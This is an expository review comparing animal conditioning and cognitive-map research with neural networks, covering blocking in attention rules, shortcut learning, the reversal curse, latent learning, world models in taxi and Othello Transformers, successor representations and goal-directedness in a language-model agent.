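The index is 0 if earlier training makes no difference and 1 if B gains nothing. In the earlier worked example of Kamin's experiment, α was 0.5 and *p* was 3, so the index is 0.875, which matches B's gain of 0.0625 instead of 0.5. The number of joint trials doesn't affect the index, but more trials with A alone make blocking more complete, as they did in Kamin's rats. Under linear attention, B gains the same amount on every joint trial whatever A already predicts, so the index is 0.

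The derivation assumes that A and B have perpendicular keys of length 1 and that the pair's key is the sum of those two keys. With α at 0.3 and eight trials, the index is 0.942. When Qiao used less tidy cue vectors and rescaled the pair's key to length 1, the index fell to 0.672.

### What happens in trained models

The results so far follow necessarily from the algebra. In a trained model, learned weights turn the cues into keys, which could have removed the blocking. Qiao therefore trained small networks with one or two layers to recall which outcome went with which cue, using 4 to 16 random pairs at a time. The training included no conditioning experiments. Qiao ran those afterwards, within a single input and with the weights fixed.

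In one-layer models, the blocking index was 0.084 for DeltaNet and 0.002 for linear attention. This index depends only on the direction of the output vector, so these figures can't be compared with 0.942, and a blocked cue that produced a weak response in the right direction would look unblocked. Qiao therefore added a second test, which presented B together with another cue that predicted a different outcome. If B had been blocked, the response should be closer to the other cue's outcome. The effect was 0.103 for DeltaNet and 0.017 for linear attention in one-layer models, and 0.109 and 0.021 in two-layer models. These results are good evidence that error-correcting attention still produces some blocking after training, but they don't reliably measure how much.

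Overshadowing is a related effect, in which a strong cue reduces what an animal learns about a weaker one presented with it. When Qiao ran the bare rules with one cue three times as intense as the other, the response to the intense cue was also about three times as large under both linear attention (3.04) and DeltaNet (3.12). Under linear attention the cues do not really compete, because by its equation the weaker cue would have gained just as much alone.

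The rules differ more clearly on extinction. A trial without an outcome has a value of zero, so linear attention adds nothing and leaves the association unchanged. In DeltaNet, the same trial produces a negative error, which shrinks the response to that cue. Another variant multiplies all stored associations by a number below 1 at each step, so they all fade whichever cue appears. The table compares the bare rules with trained one-layer models.

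| Type of attention | Response lost in extinction, bare rule | Response lost in extinction, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 0% |
| Linear with fading | 18% | 1% |
| DeltaNet | 97% | 96% |
| Softmax | 50% | 99% |

Qiao proves that spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished response after a rest, cannot happen in a single table under the first three rules if the later cues' keys are perpendicular to the extinguished cue's key. Nothing those later cues add can raise the response to the extinguished one. The proof doesn't cover networks with several layers or overlapping keys. Across 60 trained models in 20 settings, the largest average recovery was 0.29% of the original response.

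Unlike the animals, DeltaNet does seem to erase an association when it is extinguished. Two-layer DeltaNet models at first seemed to recover 8.11% of the response. However, the models tended to produce the one outcome in their input whatever the cue, and some tests came later in the input than anything in training. When Qiao added a comparison cue that was new to the models and kept the tests within the trained range, the recovery almost disappeared. DeltaNet's rule on its own also shows almost no savings, the faster relearning that would be expected if a trace of the association remained. After extinction, one new pairing had only 1.06 times the effect that the same pairing had on a new cue.

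These results do not apply to most language models, which use softmax attention. Softmax attention keeps the key and value of every earlier token and returns an average of the values, with more weight on those whose keys match the query. It has no table for an error to correct, and Qiao found no exact counterpart for it among the theories of conditioning. In the second blocking test, its blocking effect was only 0.014, so it behaved much like linear attention. The extinction results show that the formula alone does not reliably predict how a trained model behaves. Averaging equal numbers of trials with and without the outcome should halve the response, but the trained model lost nearly all of it, probably because it had learned to favour recent trials.

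*Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) makes a looser comparison for ordinary language models. It adapts the Rescorla-Wagner formula to models whose input mixes several types of context, and defines association strength as the probability that the model bases its output on one type. The paper presents this as an analogy and does not identify an update of that form inside the network.

### Competition between cues during training

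The slow kind of learning also corrects errors. Suppose a one-layer network adds up the weights of the cues present and turns the sum into a probability *p* for the correct category. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a training step raises the weight of each cue present by

Δ*w* = learning rate × (1 − *p*)

As in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, all the cues share one error. An untrained network with *p* at 0.5 has an error of 0.5. If training on cue A has already raised *p* to 0.95, the error when B joins it is only 0.05, so B's first gain is a tenth of what it would have been. Because *p* never quite reaches 1, B keeps gaining slowly and blocking is never total. In a deeper network, training also changes the hidden layers, so only experiments can show whether cues still compete.

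*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this competition gradient starvation. It analyzed features that differ in frequency, where learning the common ones uses up the error signal needed to learn the rare ones. In one demonstration, a network that could tell cats from dogs by the brightness of the picture did not learn features such as whiskers. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a two-layer network to separate two classes of points on a plane. The network normally used both coordinates, but when a small shift made the horizontal coordinate sufficient by itself, it used only that one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the 2020 paper proved that strengthening one feature weakens the trained network's response to another, but did not show that the gradients shrink over training.

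These networks had both features available from the start, so the results resemble overshadowing more than blocking. The same is true of *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), which trained three types of network on images where several cues predicted the label equally well. On simple shapes, all three relied almost entirely on colour. When colour no longer predicted the label, they relied on scale instead, so they had been able to learn about scale.

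*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) comes closer to Kamin's design. It divided a network into parallel pathways and briefly stopped one from learning, which gave the other a head start. These interruptions had a larger effect on what deeper networks learned.

A network may still register a cue that doesn't affect its output. In a 2020 experiment, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either the digit or the photograph was enough to determine the category. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, even after large changes to the photograph. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on this task do respond to the photographs when the analysis keeps only their most important components. The rats in Kamin's blocking experiment also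 noticed the added light, so a missing response is poor evidence in both rats and networks that a cue went unregistered.

Competition can also help the weaker cue. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once a network has fully learned a shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no error, so the few that contradict it dominate further training. This follows from the same error term and resembles Kamin's finding that a stronger shock restored learning about the added light. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the amount of data also matters, since more data can rule out trivial shortcuts but can also lead a network to learn complex, unreliable cues. A mathematical analysis in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that computing each update from the whole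 training set favours shortcuts, while small random batches favour the features that are strictly correct.

### Conditioning a vision network

Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026), in *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted a human conditioning experiment to a network that rates how pleasant a picture is, from 1 to 9. They built the network from a VGG-16 already trained to classify photographs and trained its later layers to predict people's ratings. They then trained the network to predict the rating of an emotional photograph shown in one quarter of an image, with a striped pattern in another quarter. Stripes at 45° always appeared with unpleasant photographs, and stripes at 135° with pleasant ones.

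Before this training, the network gave the two patterns neutral ratings of 5.37 and 5.48 when they were shown alone. Afterwards it gave them 2.31 and 8.01. The effect did not occur when the researchers randomised the photographs' ratings, and it was weaker when they moved the stripes to other parts of the image.

Error correction implies that this worked only because the network was not very good at rating the photographs. The photograph is also a cue, and the network had already trained on similar ones. If it had predicted every rating perfectly, there would have been no error, and the network would not have learned to use the stripes. But its predictions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.44. Repeating the experiment with a network that already rates these photographs accurately would be a simple test of blocking.

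Leem and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish the two orientations using the network's activations from before conditioning. The classifiers were 100% accurate on those activations but 50% accurate, or at chance, on activations from afterwards. The researchers conclude that a new emotional code had overwritten the information about orientation. This goes too far, because the conditioned network gives the two orientations opposite ratings and so must still distinguish them. The code had changed too much for the old classifiers to work. Classifiers trained on the new activations would show how much information about orientation remained.

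The ratings also spread to untrained orientations, returning towards neutral as the stripes moved further from 45° or 135°. Spence's explanation of transposition relies on such spread. But the trained orientations were at right angles, so tilting the stripes either way from 45° brings them equally close to 135°. Spence's account therefore predicts no shift in the preferred orientation, and the experiment cannot test for one.

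There appears to be no direct test of transposition in modern trained networks. The nearest work concerns transitive inference, in which a learner that knows A beats B and B beats C must judge A against C. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports networks that do this perfectly. However, a learner can solve this task by giving each item a single value, whereas transposition tests on distant pairs are meant to find choices that such values cannot explain.

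### Effects that modellers built in and effects that emerged

A conditioning effect is more informative if nobody designed the network to produce it. Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, built a recurrent network modelled on cortical neurons that reproduces blocking, overshadowing, extinction and faster relearning. Learning depends on surprise, which is 1 minus the strength of the expectation. To study two cues, Vafidis and Rangel gave each cue its own network and added the two expectations. If the first cue already produces an expectation of 0.9, the surprise is 0.1 and the second cue gains little. The model may describe the cortex well, but its blocking follows from the modellers' choice to add the expectations.

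Training may also leave a built-in mechanism almost unused. Qiao based an attention rule on a 1980 theory by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, in which animals learn faster about cues whose outcomes have been hard to predict. With suitable settings, the rule behaved as the theory predicts. Qiao then designed a task to favour the rule, in which some cues had stable outcomes and others had outcomes that kept changing. The trained models scored 0.755, compared with 0.759 for DeltaNet, and the parameter controlling the new mechanism stayed close to its starting value of zero.

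Renewal is a better example of an effect that emerged. In renewal, an animal learns a response in one place, loses it through extinction in another, and responds again on returning to the first. According to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, experiments have found renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons. In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) used reward to train agents to navigate virtual environments from camera images alone. They gave the agents no representation of context and no signal when it changed. Agents with intact memory still developed distinct codes for the contexts and showed renewal, while agents with impaired memory did not.

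*Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* found the same renewal effect in deep Q-networks, a common design for agents that learn from reward. The effect disappeared when the researchers disabled experience replay, which retrains the agent on stored experiences. This suggests that renewal occurs because replay keeps training the agent on rewarded trials from the first place while it is losing the response in the second. This explanation differs from Bouton's, in which extinction adds an inhibitory link, although the behaviour looks the same.

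### Associative training and what it produces

The similarity between gradient descent and conditioning has also revived a philosophical position. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that if AI systems are useful models of human learning, their success supports a modest form of associationism. The argument has three steps:

1. Most successful AI systems depend on supervised learning, which includes the training by prediction that produces language models. People need not supply the targets. For an image generator, the target is the noise that a program has added to a picture. For a game-playing network that predicts the value of a position, it comes from the network's own later predictions.
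2. This kind of learning has two features that associationists attributed to the mind. It uses the same rule in every domain, and it proceeds by small corrections of error. Bayesian theories also describe all learning in one way, but they need a separate set of hypotheses for each domain.
3. The main objection to associationism was that such learning is too weak to produce structured thought. Systems trained this way now play chess and solve difficult mathematical problems, so the objection has lost most of its force.

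Rothschild cautions that much of the success comes from architectures that no associationist imagined, and that this success leaves open how much domain-specific structure people are born with. Rothschild also accepts that what associative training produces "is not itself associationist".

This last concession limits what the argument implies about part-based accounts, which covered what an animal has learned as well as how it learns. We can't infer what it has learned from how it learns. Reward shaped the Sokoban agent's weights gradually, yet the agent learned to form plans. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) describes another case, in which slow training across many tasks produces a network that can learn a new task with its weights fixed. Such a network's exploration can look more like testing hypotheses than random trial and error. The slow training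 rule also doesn't determine the fast rule by which the trained network learns. In Qiao's models, the same training method produced blocking with DeltaNet's attention but hardly any with linear attention.

It is also debatable whether gradient descent in a deep network counts as associative. Rothschild quotes the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who defines associative learning as the formation of excitatory or inhibitory links between representations of events. A one-layer network fits this definition, since each weight links a cue to an outcome. In a deep network, training also changes the representations, as it did when Leem and colleagues conditioned one. Rothschild avoids the problem by defining associationism more abstractly, as gradual error correction by a uniform rule without symbolic inference. Deep learning plausibly fits that definition whether the network learns to plan, to use reusable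 parts, or to store a separate code for every case.

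## Do networks learn a map of their domain or only the routes they practised?

A map in Tolman's sense lets a rat work out routes it has never practised. For a network, a map is a representation of the situations that can arise in its domain and how each leads to others, and the network can use this representation for more than one goal. The domain might be a maze, a city, a board game or a body of facts.

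Researchers test whether a network has learned a map of its domain by giving it a new goal, pushing it off its usual route or changing what an outcome is worth.

### Facts that work in one direction

Latent learning means picking up information that is irrelevant to the current task but useful for a later one. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that networks usually fail to do this when they learn by changing their weights.

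One of their examples is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2024. A language model trained on "X is Y's son" often fails to learn that Y is X's parent, although it easily draws that conclusion when the sentence is in its prompt. The table shows the expected pattern for a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle".

| Question | Fact in the prompt | Fact only in the training data |
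|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

Lampinen and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on 20,000 invented facts, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that fep are meeker than dax. The training data also included all but 200 of the 20,000 reversed facts, and some texts gave a fact and its reversal together. The models therefore had plenty of chances to learn that "meeker" is the reverse of "fiercer". But their accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero, even though they had learned the original facts.

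In another test, the models learned 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 input symbols with other symbols. Some training texts gave a codebook's name and its full definition, while others gave the name, a message and the message in code. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a coded message. The models could recite these definitions, and they could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but they almost always failed to encode them when it wasn't.

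The models could recall a pair of symbols from the codebook's name when reciting the definition, but not when writing in code, so what they had learned was tied to the task. Reversed word order can't explain this failure, because both tasks go from input symbol to output symbol. The models also hadn't just memorised messages, since they could encode new ones made of practised symbols.

A model can sometimes answer a question it wasn't trained on by association. In another set of invented facts, similar things had similar properties, so a model that had never been trained on the statement "eagles have wings" could guess it from what it had learned about birds. Models did fairly well on reversals in this set, but did worse when the wrong options were just as closely associated with the question. A correct answer to a new question is therefore weak evidence of latent learning unless the test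 rules out guessing by association.

### Fifteen goals and five objects on the way

Lampinen and colleagues also built mazes modelled on the rat experiments. Each was a grid of rooms containing 20 objects, and the agent could see only the 5 × 5 squares around it. During training, 15 of the objects were goals. The agent often passed the other five, but it never had to go to them in that maze until the test.

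The researchers trained some agents with rewards on images of 3,072 mazes, and trained others to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. The reward-trained agents also had to reconstruct what they saw, so they couldn't ignore the objects they passed. Both kinds of agent did much worse on the five objects than on the 15 practised goals. Their scores stayed above zero because an agent exploring a maze will sometimes come across the object it needs without having learned where it is, which can't happen in the text tasks.

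The researchers then trained and tested other models with earlier texts or episodes in their input, including at least one that contained the necessary information. This moves a question from the right-hand column of the earlier table to the middle one. These models did very well on the missing reversals and the missing code symbols. Agents with retrieved episodes also reached the five objects significantly more often than agents without them, but still much less often than they reached practised goals.

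Retrieving irrelevant texts didn't help with the reversals, so the benefit came from the content of the retrieved texts, not just from longer inputs. The models also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. When no training text gave a fact and its reversal together, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12%, even with the relevant fact in the input.

Because the researchers chose the episodes, these experiments show what retrieval could achieve if it always found the right memory. In the imitation mazes, they chose episodes that included the object and began at or near the agent's current position. An agent could therefore reach the object by following the old route until the object came into view. Its success would show that it can use information about an object it had only passed, but not that it has a map of the maze.

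The maze test resembles experiments in which rats passed food and water when they wanted neither, then went to the right place once they were hungry or thirsty. It doesn't check for the weaker evidence from Blodgett's design, in which earlier exploration speeds up learning after the first reward. An agent that fails on its first attempt to reach a red sphere might still learn the way faster than one that had never been in the maze.

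Lampinen and colleagues suggest that animals overcome this limit with episodic memory (memory of particular experiences), which depends on a brain region called the hippocampus. The evidence from rats is mixed, since damage to the hippocampus has impaired latent learning in some experiments but not in others. Another remedy for networks is to generate the reversed facts and add them to the training data, but then someone has to guess in advance which questions will matter.

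### Training without scores

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim that language models do show latent learning. They had models write several answers to each mathematical problem. In ordinary reward training of this kind, each answer's "advantage" depends on how far its score is above or below the average for that problem, and answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Xiong and colleagues first trained the models without rewards, setting every advantage to 1 so that right and wrong answers counted equally, and using a penalty to keep each model close to its starting point. They then switched to ordinary reward training.

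During the unrewarded phase, average accuracy on six mathematical tests rose for all six models, for example from 9.4% to 22.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. After the reward phase, this model reached 41.3%, compared with 40.6% for a copy rewarded throughout. Across the six models, the advantage of starting without rewards was between 0.4 and 3.1 percentage points. Even the largest gain is weak evidence, because about 2.5 of the 3.1 points came from five more correct answers on two competition papers with 30 and 40 problems, which count as much in the average as the longer tests.

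Xiong and colleagues disagree with Lampinen and colleagues mostly about what to measure. Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy on the kind of problem the models had practised, whereas the maze and codebook tests measured whether a model could use incidental information for a different purpose. During the unrewarded phase, the models received questions but no answers or new facts, so any improvement must have come from better use of abilities they already had. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school-level word problems rose from 23.0% to 64.4%, perhaps partly because it learned to give answers in the format the scoring program required.

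The improvement was visible before the reward phase began, so it wasn't latent in the sense of being hidden until a reward appeared. Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that unrewarded training can't make performance worse, but it relies heavily on the assumption that wherever the current model differs from the reference model, the current model gives more weight to the more useful words. The results suggest a useful way to begin training, but they don't show that the models had learned anything like the layout of a maze.

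### Good directions from a bad map

A network could in principle work out a city's street plan from journeys alone. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether Transformers do this, using directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions between them. The networks never received the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

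One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three almost always chose a legal next turn. On journeys that weren't in its training data, the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

However, choosing a legal next move can require very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, would move legally in more than 99% of positions, because hardly any columns are full until late in the game. A researcher may have to look many moves ahead to find out whether a model distinguishes two positions.

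Their stricter tests therefore use longer continuations. If two routes take a taxi to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The compression score is the share of such cases in which the model allows the same continuations after each route. If the routes end at different intersections or have different destinations, some continuations are possible after one route but not the other. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model allows only after the correct route. The table compares both scores with a linear probe for the taxi's current intersection.

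| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, varied lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The low recall of the first two models isn't good evidence that they lack a map. They learned to give efficient directions, so they should give legal but roundabout continuations a very low probability, and the test counts any turn with a probability below 1% as one the model doesn't allow. This doesn't explain the first model's low compression score, because the shortest way on from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. But the compression test is very strict. If a model gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one route to a corner and 0.9% after another, that pair of routes counts as a failure.

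Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't be explained otherwise. For the model trained on random walks, the result included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. For comparison, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. Those routes produced a map much closer to the real one. The model's errors must therefore follow some pattern that makes them harder to reconcile with the real streets than random errors are.

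### Pushing a taxi off its route

To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one. The model then had to continue from the new position. The table shows how often it still produced a valid route to the destination.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
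|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, varied lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path model seems to have recovered from very few detours. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two-thirds of journeys would have none (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68). That is close to the 69% of routes that were valid.

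Tolman and Honzik's rats had to find a way around a blocked path, whereas in these detours every street in Manhattan stayed open and the model only had to keep track of where it was. The models trained on shortest paths had never seen a journey with a wrong turn, while random walks include many turns that lead away from the destination. The failure of the first two models is good evidence that they depended on the kind of route they had practised.

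It is less clear that an incoherent map causes this failure. The model trained on random walks handled most detours, even though its implied map was the one with the impossible streets. Across the three models, higher compression and distinction scores went with better recovery, but the models also differed in size and in training data, which ranged from 120 million tokens for the shortest-path model to 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on varied shortest paths had 1.7 billion tokens and did worst.

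The same contrast appeared in the board game Othello, where championship games, like shortest routes, cover only a small part of what can happen. A network trained on championship games did badly on the compression and distinction tests and failed as soon as the researchers replaced some of its moves, while one trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests and kept making legal moves.

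### What a little more training brings out

Another way to look for a map is to teach the network something new and see which patterns it favours. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described earlier, it retrains the network. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when its data are compatible with several.

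In one of their tests, the network reads a list of moves along a corridor with up to five positions. From position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples and asked it to label new lists of moves. They repeated this with many random labellings. If the network relies on position, it should always give the same label to lists that end in the same place, while its labels for lists that end in different places should vary independently.

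Each half of the test gives a score of 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative network. With five positions, a Transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different ones, although it had always chosen legal moves in its original task. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks did better in shorter corridors.

In Othello, training on 20 million games didn't give the Transformer a stronger tendency to rely on the board. It scored 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a copy that began the new tasks with random weights. The networks seemed instead to group boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one network to reproduce the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. Its original task was to predict legal moves, and it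 had apparently learned about as much of the board as that task required.

The most striking result concerns planets. A Transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems could predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

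The researchers trained the network further to predict these forces, but its predictions for our solar system were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 other solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities reproduced Newton's law every time.

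This comparison is partly unfair to the Transformer. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain little information about the mass, which is needed to calculate the force. The comparison model received the masses directly. But this difference doesn't explain the Transformer's poor results for our own solar system, where the planets' masses stay the same and the Transformer had received the true forces at 1% of the points.

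The inductive bias probe tests whether a network draws on a representation of the board or the solar system when it learns a new task from a few examples. A network might represent the board and use it to choose moves, but draw on something else when learning the new task. In that respect, the probe resembles tests for latent learning. The scores have some practical value, because networks that scored higher also learned new Othello tasks better, such as deciding which colour had more pieces.

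### A bag of heuristics or a rough map?

These failures have encouraged the hypothesis that many networks learn a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that together cover the training cases. Such a taxi model might have one rule for leaving a particular bridge and another for driving up a particular avenue, with nothing to keep the rules consistent about where the streets are. It would give good directions on familiar kinds of journey and fail when a detour led to a situation that its rules didn't cover. The 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues cites two 2024 studies, one of Othello and one of arithmetic, that reached this conclusion by examining networks' internal computations.

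The hypothesis risks becoming unfalsifiable if it is applied to all networks. Any computation can be divided into simple rules if there is no limit on their number, just as any computer program runs on simple logic gates. Local rules can also combine into a larger plan, as in the Sokoban agent, where each kernel extends a path by a square or so and together the kernels plan for the whole board. And a network can combine heuristics with a more general method, as Leela does when a heuristic that favours safe moves overrides the result of its look-ahead.

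The hypothesis would be more useful if it stated that the rules don't share a representation of the current state, because that can be tested. If all of a taxi model's turns depend on a single representation of its location, changing that representation should make all of them fit the new location. If the model is a bag of separate rules, the same change should affect only some turns.

People who think that networks do learn maps can reply that a map with gaps and errors is still a map, and can still help someone find their way. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model supports this reply, because it depends on what a network represents rather than on how accurate its answers are. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network contains a simplified floor plan of a living room. The floor plan leaves out most of what is in the room, but it counts as a world model if a simple function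 can recover it from the network's activations.

By this standard, the taxi models at least represent the current intersection. A linear probe could identify it from their activations in more than 90% of cases, compared with 10% for an untrained network, so the information wasn't simply available in the input. Vafa and colleagues didn't test whether changing those activations changed the directions, so it is unclear whether the models use the information.

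The two groups also test different things. Li and colleagues restrict their definition to the current state of the world and leave aside the effects of actions, while the Manhattan tests concern which moves are possible next and where they lead. A network could represent its current corner accurately but the connections between corners badly. It would then have part of a map, and would probably be better at reporting its position than at finding a new route.

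Unless there is a limit on how imperfect a map can be, the claim that a network has an imperfect map is as hard to refute as the strongest version of the heuristics hypothesis. An imperfect map should still help with journeys that nobody planned when drawing it, as a sketch without side streets does. The models trained on shortest paths fail this test, because almost any departure from the kinds of route they had practised left them unable to navigate. The model trained on random walks largely passes, even though its map includes impossible streets.

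### Adapting to a new reward without a map

An animal might seem to need a map to adapt when a food loses its value, but a simpler kind of knowledge is enough. Peter Dayan proposed one form of it in 1993, the successor representation. For each situation, an agent with a successor representation stores how often it can expect to visit every other situation in future, with later visits counting for less. It keeps the rewards separately, and combines the two to calculate the value of a situation *s*:

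*V*(*s*) = *M*(*s*, *s*₁)*R*(*s*₁) + *M*(*s*, *s*₂)*R*(*s*₂) + …

Here *M*(*s*, *s*₁) is the expected number of visits to *s*₁ after starting in *s*, and *R*(*s*₁) is the reward there.

Suppose a maze has two corridors. The left one passes through rooms L1 and L2 and ends at food pellets worth 8. The right one passes through R1 and R2 and ends at sugar water worth 4. Each reward is two steps from the first room in its corridor. If each step halves the weight of a visit, both rewards have a weight of 0.25 from those rooms. The value of L1 is 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the value of R1 is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the agent goes left.

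Suppose the agent learns outside the maze that the pellets are worthless. *R* for the pellets falls to 0, so the value of L1 becomes 0.25 × 0 = 0. On its next visit the agent goes right, although it has had no new experience in the maze.

A blocked path does not immediately change the agent's choice. Suppose instead that the pellets keep their value, but an experimenter puts the agent in L2 and lets it discover that the way to the pellets is closed. The agent can correct its expectations for L2. Its expectations for L1 are stored separately and still give the pellets a weight of 0.25, so L1 keeps its value of 2 and the agent goes left. The correction reaches L1 only after the agent walks from L1 to L2 again or replays a memory of doing so. With a learning rate of 0.5, one such walk reduces the weight to 0.125 and the value of L1 to 1, which only makes the two corridors equal.

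The table compares this agent with one that stores only a value for each room and one that stores the links between rooms and works out the values when it needs them.

| What the agent stores | At first | Pellets become worthless | Path from L2 to pellets closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value for each room | L1 = 2, R1 = 1: left | L1 = 2, R1 = 1: left | L1 = 2, R1 = 1: left |
| Expected visits and rewards | L1 = 2, R1 = 1: left | L1 = 0, R1 = 1: right | L1 = 2, R1 = 1: left |
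| Links between rooms and rewards | L1 = 2, R1 = 1: left | L1 = 0, R1 = 1: right | L1 = 0, R1 = 1: right |

Adapting to devaluation therefore shows that an agent keeps the outcome separate from its value, but not that it has a map. Telling the last two agents apart requires blocking a path. The successor representation also depends on the agent's habits, because it records where the agent's usual behaviour leads. If the agent usually walks past the door to a side room, the expected number of visits to that room is close to zero. When the room becomes valuable, its reward therefore has almost no effect on the agent's choices. The room is much like the objects that Lampinen and colleagues' agents had passed but never used as goals.

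### A devaluation test for artificial agents

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe how to run a devaluation experiment on an artificial agent, but do not run it themselves. Their example concerns two explanations for compulsive behaviour, in which people repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. One explanation is that they have only a weak grasp of which action leads to which outcome. The other is that their habits are too strong. The procedure has three steps:

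1. Reward an agent for responding to certain cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has any value.
3. Test both copies without feedback, so that the test itself can't teach them to stop.

If excess habit is the cause, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and it should still be able to identify which outcome each response earns. Silencing the pathway from cue to response should then stop the responding. If the cause is a weak grasp of outcomes, the length of training should matter little, the agent should be poor at identifying which outcome each response earns, and silencing that pathway shouldn't stop the responding. The silencing test is possible only if researchers can separate the two pathways inside the network.

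Language models pose another problem because their training text describes habits and how people respond when a reward loses its value. A model might reproduce the expected behaviour from those descriptions. As a control, Schulz and Scheuber propose giving an untrained copy of the agent the same history in words. If the copy behaves the same way, the agent's behaviour doesn't show that rewards produced a habit.

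The agent also needs a way to connect the new value with its earlier learning. Setting a reward to zero has no effect on a network with fixed weights unless the reward, or a description of it, is part of the input. If the researchers train the network further to change the value, they have to keep the original cues and responses out of that training. Otherwise they would be directly teaching it not to respond, which the rat experiment was designed to avoid.

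### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B could move from a start to a goal on grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid, so the model didn't have to remember or discover the layout. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. But its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start with the goal, which is evidence that it didn't rely on particular layouts.

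Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model would ignore a useless key. When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of attempts. They suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys usually help the player.

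This resembles a habit that continues after its outcome has lost its value, but it isn't a devaluation experiment. That would require first training the model to collect keys for a reward and then removing the reward, whereas here the key was useless from the start. On the grid with two equal routes, collecting the key didn't lengthen the journey, so a preference for keys there may be harmless and gives little evidence about whether the model could adjust to a change in value.

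The researchers then looked for a map in the model's activations. A probe with a hidden layer correctly identified what was in each square about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but showed walls poorly. After the model had reasoned in text about its next move, the maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

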